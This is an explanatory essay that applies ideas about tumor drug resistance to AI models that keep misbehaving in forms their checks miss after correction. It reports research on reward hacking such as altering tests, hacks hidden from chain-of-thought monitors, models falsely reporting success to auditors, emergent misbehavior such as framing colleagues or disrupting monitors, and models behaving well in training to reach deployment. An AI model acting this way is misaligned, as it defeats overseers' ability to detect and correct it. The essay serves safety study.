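Breaks in treatment have slowed or reversed resistance in laboratory studies of prostate cancer and melanoma, but Strobl and colleagues call the clinical results inconclusive. One reason may be that tumors regain sensitivity in different ways, so a fixed schedule may suit only some of them. In melanoma, for example, some resistant cells come to depend on the drug and are harmed when it stops, while others switch back to being sensitive.

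Breaks in treatment also let sensitive cells grow. Even for drugs that increase tolerance in proportion to the dose, Gunnarsson and colleagues found that stopping treatment for 20–30% of the time or more made the tumor grow considerably faster and raised the average dose needed to control it. A lower dose and a break are therefore not interchangeable. To choose between them, doctors would need to know how the drug affects both the switch from sensitive to tolerant and the switch back. There are still no established markers for tracking tolerant cells in patients.

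## What "pre-existing" and "induced" would mean for AI models

AI developers face a similar question when they penalize an unwanted behavior and later find that the model still does it in a form their checks miss. The model may have occasionally shown that form before the penalty, or the penalty may have produced it. Some of the reasoning about tumors applies here, but training doesn't change a model the same way a drug changes a population of cells.

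A language model is a mathematical function that can have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program builds a response by repeatedly picking a piece at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers first adjust the parameters to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then train the model on examples of good responses (fine-tuning). Many also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A saved copy of the parameters is called a checkpoint.

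Scoring can reward the wrong behavior. A model scored on whether its code passes a set of tests may alter the tests instead of solving the problem, which is an example of reward hacking. Developers may then apply corrective pressure, meaning penalties, safety training or selection against the behavior. An evasive failure is unwanted behavior that continues after correction in a form the checks miss.

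### What plays the part of the cell

One could treat separate training runs as the cells, or the candidate models from which a developer chooses one to release. For a single model, the closest equivalent is the set of responses it can give to the same prompt. Correction makes some of them rarer and others more common, as a drug does with clones. An evasive failure can then be:

- pre-existing, if the model already gave such responses before the correction began;
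- predisposed, if the model did not yet give them at a measurable rate, but its state made it likelier than other models to do so after the same correction;
- induced, if the responses would not have appeared, or would have appeared more rarely, without the correction.

A failure can be both predisposed and induced, like the lasting resistance of the melanoma cells.

These definitions need a minimum rate. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so without a minimum, every failure would count as pre-existing. One sensible minimum is the rate at which a response would probably occur at least once during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that current models probably finish RL without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

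A rise in the evasive share of failures after a penalty does not show that the penalty induced evasion. Suppose a model gives 1,000 visibly bad responses and 10 evasive ones per million responses. If a penalty removes 99% of the visibly bad responses and none of the evasive ones, the evasive share of failures rises from about 1% to 50%, even though the model still gives 10 evasive responses per million.

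### Failures too rare for a test to find

If each response has a probability p of containing a certain failure, the probability that a test of n responses contains no such failures is about e^(−pn). This is the Goldie–Coldman formula with responses in place of cell divisions. If the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses, a test of 10,000 responses will miss it about 90% of the time, yet ten million uses would produce about 100 such failures. A test would need about 300,000 responses to have a 95% chance of finding one.

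In practice, the chance of failure varies greatly between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test itself. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. When that behavior is producing a specific text, they can calculate the chance from the model's own probabilities even if the text never appears in a test, whereas a biopsy allows no comparable calculation.

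Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n, roughly,

−ln Q(n) = Cn^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure chance above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above one in 10,000. The left side has then fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 4.1, so one prompt in 100,000 should have a failure chance above about one in 60.

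They tested the method on several Claude models, using prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed the transformed probabilities followed a bell curve, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

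The forecast assumes that prompts in the test and in use come from the same source, and that the test includes the riskiest kinds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the other prompts may be little help in predicting the model's response to it, much as a biopsy can miss a resistant clone elsewhere in the tumor.

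Other methods use samples more efficiently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that draws more samples for harder problems. To learn whether a failure was pre-existing, developers would have to apply such methods to the checkpoint from before the correction, because testing only the corrected model shows how common the failure is now.

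### Repeating the training

The nearest equivalent of a fluctuation test is to train several copies of one checkpoint with the same penalty but different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Suppose ten copies each give 10,000 responses, and the average is 20 failures per copy. If all copies have the same failure rate, most counts should fall between about 11 and 29. If nine copies have 2 failures and one has 182, the variance is 162 times the mean, and something unusual probably happened in that run.

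RL can produce such a jackpot because it reinforces only the responses that the model happens to give. If each response has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being evasive and each run samples 64,000 responses, about half of the runs will never produce an evasive one. In others, one may appear early, earn a high score and become more common.

Copies of a model begin to differ only when the correction starts, whereas Luria's cultures differed because of events before exposure. Wide variation among the copies therefore suggests rare chance events during correction, but it does not show whether the checkpoint could already produce the response at a low rate.

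Training runs vary this much in practice. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026, *SimHack*) recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems and noted when at least half of a model's responses were reward hacks. For each of eight training recipes, they ran the same starting model ten times with different seeds. The median time to reach 50% in five of these runs differed from the median for the other five by 24% on average. The initial hacking rate did not determine the timing either, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%.

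Outcomes can also split into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report that some models master a task while others, trained identically except for the seed, do not. This resembles a jackpot, but the seeds in such studies can also change the model's initial parameters, so the runs may not start from the same checkpoint. The split may also come from a learning threshold rather than from one rare response that training multiplied.

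The result of a single run can therefore be misleading. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two ways of protecting a model against harmful retraining, scored by how harmful the model becomes after an attack. With three seeds, one method scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and the other scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. The first seed alone would have made the less reliable method look better.

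Testing each model on more prompts does not make up for having few runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) treats the run as the unit of analysis and notes that with four or five runs per condition, the smallest p-value its test can give is 0.008. That many runs is enough to detect a large, consistent difference but not a rare jackpot. If one run in 20 develops an evasive failure, a set of five runs will include no such case 77% of the time.

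### Why similar results are ambiguous

If all copies of the same checkpoint develop the same evasive failure, the checkpoint may already have contained it, or the penalty may reliably induce it, and the agreement between copies doesn't show which.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show how much copies of a pretrained model can inherit from it. They took 75 small language models, three from separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave each the same safety training twice with different seeds. They then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training. Failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between two copies of the same pretrained model, but at 0.81 between models pretrained separately on the same data. Repeating the pretraining as well as the correction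 would therefore be closer to Luria's separate cultures, though far more expensive.

Developers can tell the explanations apart by sampling the checkpoint from before the penalty and by running the same training without the penalty. The table gives invented rates of an evasive response, where 0% means too rare to measure.

| Origin | Before training | After training without the penalty | After training with the penalty | With the penalty, from a different checkpoint |
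|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing, then more common under the penalty | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20% | Depends on the checkpoint |
| Caused by the rest of the training | 0% | 20% | 20% | Depends on the checkpoint |
| Predisposed and induced | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Induced in both checkpoints | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The control run matters because ordinary training can also change the behavior. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used the same kind of control, but studied training that rewarded hacking instead of penalizing it. After that training, one model hacked on 52% of a set of coding tasks and another on 13%, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after standard coding RL. Rewarding hacks may account for only about half of the second model's 13%.

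Researchers can also plant a behavior at a known rate, much as Hata and colleagues added labeled resistant cells to their cultures. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an experiment to predict which types of cheating answer RL would exploit. Models were fine-tuned on data in which 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of examples contained a given type, with a 0% control.

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a predisposition. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this approach to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those people make. Two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, were each fine-tuned on two datasets with three seeds. Across 32 biases, models that shared pretraining were more alike than models that shared fine-tuning data.

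Some of these biases were barely measurable before fine-tuning. One test measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether prior beliefs affect judgments of logical arguments. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. This pattern is consistent with fine-tuning bringing out a predisposition. However, the two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their pretraining data.

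### Whether RL only selects

Some researchers think that RL only makes existing responses more common. To test this, they measure how often a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, before and after RL. If the pre-RL model catches up as k grows, it could already produce the successful responses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the gap between the two models narrowed as k approached 256 in tests of factual recall. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the gap persisted up to k = 512 when the pre-RL model had learned the component skills of a task but not how to combine them, and concluded that RL had created a new ability.

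That conclusion has the same weakness as a negative biopsy. A response with a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in 512 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) challenges the selection view with a response that RL raised from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, but that response was already present before training, so its rise is compatible with selection.

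Deng and colleagues' simulator allows for both processes. It multiplies the current probability of each behavior by one term, which amplifies or suppresses what the model already does. It adds a second term for new changes. These resemble the separate terms for selection and induction in Greene and colleagues' tumor model. But training on one prompt can change responses to others, so a behavior that is new for one prompt may have already existed for another.

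### Where the comparison fails

Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help the cell, whereas feedback guides each change in a model's parameters. Chance affects which responses the model gives during training, but the algorithm then calculates how to make the rewarded ones more likely. Training can therefore build up an evasive response in small steps if each step lowers the penalty.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal illustrate this with a four-parameter model in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* Training penalizes the model whenever a detector reports bad behavior. The penalty falls if the behavior improves or if the detector becomes less accurate, so each correction partly improves the behavior and partly makes the detector less accurate. The equivalent in a tumor would be a drug whose effect on each cell helped shape that cell's resistance.

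Rare responses also spread differently from rare clones. Under the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, a type with share x grows at the rate x(r − r̄), where r is its fitness and r̄ is the average fitness. While the type is rare, its doubling time does not depend on its share. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) show that ordinary gradient training does not follow this equation exactly. In the simplest case of gradient training, with two responses and a fixed difference in reward, a response at 1 in 100,000 takes 100 times as long to double as one at 1 in 1,000. A very rare pre-existing response may therefore be less of a threat than an equally rare resistant cell, unless training on similar responses also makes it more common.

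All of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so there are no separate lineages to barcode. But developers can copy a checkpoint exactly, so when they discover an evasive failure, they can return to the model as it was before correction and test it repeatedly. Feldman and colleagues, by contrast, had to search a frozen sample for relatives of the surviving cells.

Finally, a model may be able to reason about its training, which a cell cannot do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes models that behave well during training and testing because this helps them reach deployment, where they can pursue other goals. Such a model might show no failures before correction and still fail in use, which would invalidate both the forecast and the comparison with a control. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the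 original left out models' reflection and deliberation, which "might be the dominant cause" of their motivations.

### Selection among models

The comparison with tumors may work better for a population of models than for a single model. If developers test many candidates, discard those that fail and build new models from the rest, hidden flaws can survive while visible ones disappear. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates have a visible flaw, one has a hidden flaw and 49 are sound. Testing removes the 50, which raises the share with a hidden flaw from 1% to 2%. Repeated rounds can raise it further if new hidden flaws keep appearing or if hidden flaws improve test scores.

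Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 AI agents that could become misaligned, meaning they no longer behaved as their developers intended. Each round removed only the misaligned agents that a detector could identify, so those it missed accumulated. This accumulation slowed over time because selection also favored agents that rarely became misaligned. Clymer and colleagues think such accumulation is probably not happening in current language-model agents.

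*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represented models as collections of beliefs and let models with better test scores leave more descendants. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a harmful group, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 32% of the final population. The simulation assumed that the harmful group scored as well as the beneficial group and better than the neutral one, so the result shows what happens when a test does not detect harm, but not how often real tests fail this way.

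Hendrycks (2024) argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favor selfish AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and AI systems can meet all three conditions. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these minimal conditions are not enough to predict selfishness. Developers copy ideas between unrelated models, redesign systems in large steps and choose traits deliberately, so the process may be closer to breeding domestic animals, which people have often selected for docility. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

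## Evidence on when AI models begin to hide misbehavior

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it because a model that cheats on a task often mentions the cheating there. A reward hack is open if the model mentions it in its reasoning and silent if it does not. Silent hacks that continue after a correction are evasive failures, since a check that relies on the reasoning can miss them. To find out whether the correction caused them, researchers need to measure how common silent hacks were beforehand and repeat the training without the correction, but few studies do both.

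### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

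Both percentages are shares of the hacks, so the silent share could have risen just because open hacks became rarer. For that to explain the whole increase, the total number of hacks would have had to fall by 69%. Instead, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the counts per 100 initial hacks changed as follows.

| | Beginning of training | End of training |
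|---|---|---|
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Open hacks | 89 | 80 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks became about four times as common, while open hacks fell by only a tenth.

Google also reports that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, probably because the model still mentioned many of its hacks but in fewer or milder words. Open hacks are unlikely to have fallen by 61%. With a silent share of 36.4%, such a fall would mean that the total number of hacks had nearly halved, which does not fit the rise in hack-like solutions. Even in that case, silent hacks would have become 1.8 times as common.

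Silent hacks were thus present from the beginning, and the penalty probably caused much of their increase. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This control is useful, but it doesn't show how often the model hacked silently.

The totals also don't show how the silent hacks increased. Training may have made existing silent solutions more common, or the model may have learned to stop mentioning hacks that it would previously have discussed. The second explanation would be more likely if the silent hacks at the end of training used tricks that had earlier appeared only in open hacks.

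### Deliberate and accidental tests at OpenAI

In 2025 Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of penalizing a model for cheating that shows in its reasoning. They used RL to train a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. In one run, the reward depended only on the result. In another, a second model also read the reasoning and lowered the reward if it found signs of cheating. Without the penalty, the model often cheated and usually wrote about it in its reasoning. With the penalty, it cheated somewhat less, but much of the remaining cheating no longer showed there.

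The run without the penalty makes this good evidence that the penalty led to hidden misbehavior. It is weaker evidence that silent cheating was new, because a model that usually writes about its cheating may sometimes omit it, as Google's model did from the beginning.

OpenAI later discovered that some of its graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought of models it had since released. The company found that its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain behavior from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, assessed this evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) and mostly agreed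 that the accident had probably done little damage.

The reviewer's main reservation was that the score could miss a rare change. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the reward only when it did, training would discourage such mentions in 15 responses per million. (The review gives 150 per million, but its two percentages multiply to 15.) The model could stop mentioning the goal without noticeably changing its overall score.

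OpenAI also compared graders that were given the reasoning with graders that were not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. But according to Redwood Research, two graders without it might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect of providing the reasoning. In a training run of ten trillion tokens (pieces of text), a 1% effect on 1.5% of the responses would be equivalent to full pressure on 1.5 billion tokens.

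OpenAI replied that nearly all of its experiments on deliberate pressure had affected more responses than the accidents did, without causing substantial changes. This is reassuring about the properties those experiments measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn more quickly to leave out rare mentions of a dangerous goal. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind.

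Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that an error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure is a reason to look for silent misbehavior in these models, but it does not show that there is any.

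OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a tendency to leave things out could also pass from one model to the next. The tendency would be pre-existing in the later model even if a penalty had induced it in the earlier one. Similarly, chemotherapy can cause a KRAS mutation that is already present when a patient first takes cetuximab.

### Silent hacks without a penalty on the reasoning

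A model can learn to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning, even if training never penalizes the reasoning's content. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four openly available models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, at the UK AI Security Institute. The models solved programming problems whose tests they could fool in three ways, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. In the first set of experiments, the prompt described these hacks but told the model not to use them. The reward depended on passing the tests and formatting the reasoning correctly, regardless of its content.

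Some runs also included a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model from changing too much during RL. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × D,

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the team trained Olmo-7B with β at 0 and at 0.02, it learned to hack at similar rates. With the penalty, however, its reasoning much more often described an honest attempt at the problem, after which it submitted a hack. The prompt had told the model that its reasoning must match its output.

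One possible explanation is that the starting model's reasoning looked like ordinary problem solving. The KL penalty would favor keeping it that way, while the reward for passing the tests changed the final program. The team suggests that the model may have memorized the hacks and so did not need to reason about them. They compared only a few runs and did not repeat them with more seeds, so they do not claim that the KL penalty caused the model to leave the hacks out of its reasoning.

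The result still matters for interpreting a run like Google's, which penalized the reasoning. If silent hacks can increase under ordinary RL, an increase during such a run does not by itself show that the penalty caused it. Researchers need to measure silent hacks in the control run too.

### Whether RL creates abilities or amplifies them

Researchers have measured models before reinforcement learning (RL) more thoroughly when studying correct answers than when studying misbehavior. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded.

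By this measure, RL can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while reducing the share it solves in many. Suppose that before RL, a model has a 2% chance per attempt on every problem. After RL, it has an 80% chance on six problems in ten and no chance on the other four. The share it solves rises from 2% to 48% with one attempt per problem, but falls from about 92% to 60% with 128 attempts.

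Yue and colleagues found this pattern across the models and types of problem they tested. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

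Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest problems in one mathematics test. The starting model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

The team also calculated how probable the trained model's responses were under the starting model, and found that they resembled the responses the starting model was most likely to give. This is further evidence that RL had amplified existing solutions, although the team checked only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

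Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods they studied did not create fundamentally new reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's responses did extend what a model could solve. Since a model can gain new abilities this way, there is further reason to check where its training data came from before attributing a behavior to a penalty.

A reply from June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities if developers put the tasks in a suitable order. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. RL with a few thousand attempts would almost never find a solution to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the chance to one in a thousand, the same number of attempts will find several solutions. The final ability would have been too rare to measure at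 the start, much like the resistance that lung cancer cells built up in steps under ALK inhibitors.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many steps might change it. Their largest models had 32 billion parameters, and leading AI companies now use far more reinforcement learning than most published experiments. The evidence is therefore strong for the models they tested but weaker for the most capable ones.

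The experiments also rewarded correct answers and did not penalize anything a monitor found. If evasive responses behave like correct ones, developers could find many of them by sampling the starting model a few hundred times per prompt. But a penalty can build up evasion in small steps, so some evasive responses may be too rare in the starting model to find this way.

### Exploits found by chance

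In some experiments, training rewards the misbehavior directly, which makes it easier to follow how a rare response becomes common. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes four environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, while an auditor checked only some of the reports. If a false report of success earned one point when unchecked and lost four when checked, for example, lying would gain points on average whenever the auditor checked fewer than one report in five. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report success whether or not their answers were correct.

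In another environment, models learned to refuse harmful requests written in the style of a safety test but comply with those written in a different style. IBM Research reports that models found both exploits by chance and used them more after being rewarded. In a third environment, the score for a summary depended on how many phrases it shared with a reference text. Models could earn a reward from the beginning by matching phrases without writing a good summary, so they did not need to discover anything rare.

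The account includes no rates for these exploits before training and no control run with the loopholes closed, so their origin is uncertain. Suppose a trained model complies with 1% of harmful requests in the test style and 30% in the other. Those rates could have arisen in two ways. If the model complied with 30% in both styles before training, then training removed most of the failure from the test style and left the other unchanged. If it complied with 2% in both, training produced most of the failure in the other style.

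IBM's team also found that models that had learned one exploit generally found others faster. A model fine-tuned on the outputs of one that cheated also cheated more, so an exploit that began by chance in one model could be pre-existing, in the sense used for tumors, in the next.

### Planting the knowledge beforehand

Golechha and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that come closer to the ideal test. They left the hacks out of the prompt and fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described them, such as blog posts and research papers, to imitate what a model might read in pretraining. Before RL began, the fine-tuned models mentioned the specific hacks 25–30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. On programming problems with no description of the hacks, the fine-tuned models used them very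 rarely, and the original models never did.

The team then trained each of the four models twice with different seeds. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. The outcome depended more on the model than on the seed, which suggests that the Olmo models were predisposed to hacking. The documents may have contributed. Running the same RL on Olmo models not exposed to them would show whether they were necessary.

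The team also tested for broader misbehavior, including whether a model would frame a colleague or disrupt a system that monitors it. Before any RL, the documents alone raised the overall misbehavior scores of the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models, but not those of the two smaller models. If the team had measured only after RL, it could have attributed all of the larger Olmo model's misbehavior to RL. In the Anthropic experiment that the team was reproducing, the documents alone had not raised the score.

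As a control, the team ran the same RL with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model scored significantly higher after learning to hack than after the control training. One run of the smaller model had the highest score in this set of experiments, but its control had also drifted toward misbehavior, so the increase due to hacking was less certain.

### How much the seed matters

The two seeds gave similar overall scores for each Olmo model but quite different results on the individual tests.

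| Model and seed | Overall misbehavior score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo-7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo-32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo-32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

If each rate comes from 100 responses, sampling noise could explain the difference in framing between the two Olmo-32B runs, but probably not the 26-point difference between the Olmo-7B runs. In another set of runs that accidentally combined the documents with the prompt describing the hacks, the Olmo-7B rates were 44% for the first seed and 71% for the second.

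These two runs show that the seed can matter a great deal, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of how much. The standard deviation of 65% and 39% is 18 points, but if such rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 8 points to beyond the largest value possible for percentages.

Results can also depend on when a model is tested. In several long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more reliably than before. The team does not know why. A developer who tested the model during the collapse might conclude that the hacking had disappeared, then mistake its return for a new behavior.
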